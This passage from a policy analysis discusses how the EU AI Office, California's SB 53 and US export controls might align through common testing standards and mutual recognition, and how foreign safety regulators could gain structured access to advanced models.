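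Common testing standards would help reduce divergence. Under the EU Code, signatories may be able to rely on international standards where these cover its provisions, and the state laws also refer to such standards. According to Christoph, the EU belongs to an international network, along with Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States, that is working on common methods of evaluation and documentation. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter urged the AI Office to cooperate more closely with other jurisdictions.

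Mutual recognition would go further, because one authority would accept compliance with another's rules. This is sensible only where the rules are about equally demanding. California could safely accept a copy of an EU incident report that contained everything SB 53 requires, but the AI Office could not safely accept every framework written under SB 53, because some may be weak. Authorities would therefore have to decide on recognition one duty at a time.

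None of these measures would resolve a conflict over access to a model. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish a control with technical parameters, so that developers know in advance which models concern it. The department could add an exemption for safety regulators in allied countries, with conditions on security and use. Techzine reports that the Commission and ENISA are preparing a plan for structured access to advanced models and a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. A secure platform would make an exemption easier to justify, but regulators would still need one if Washington again barred foreigners from using a model.
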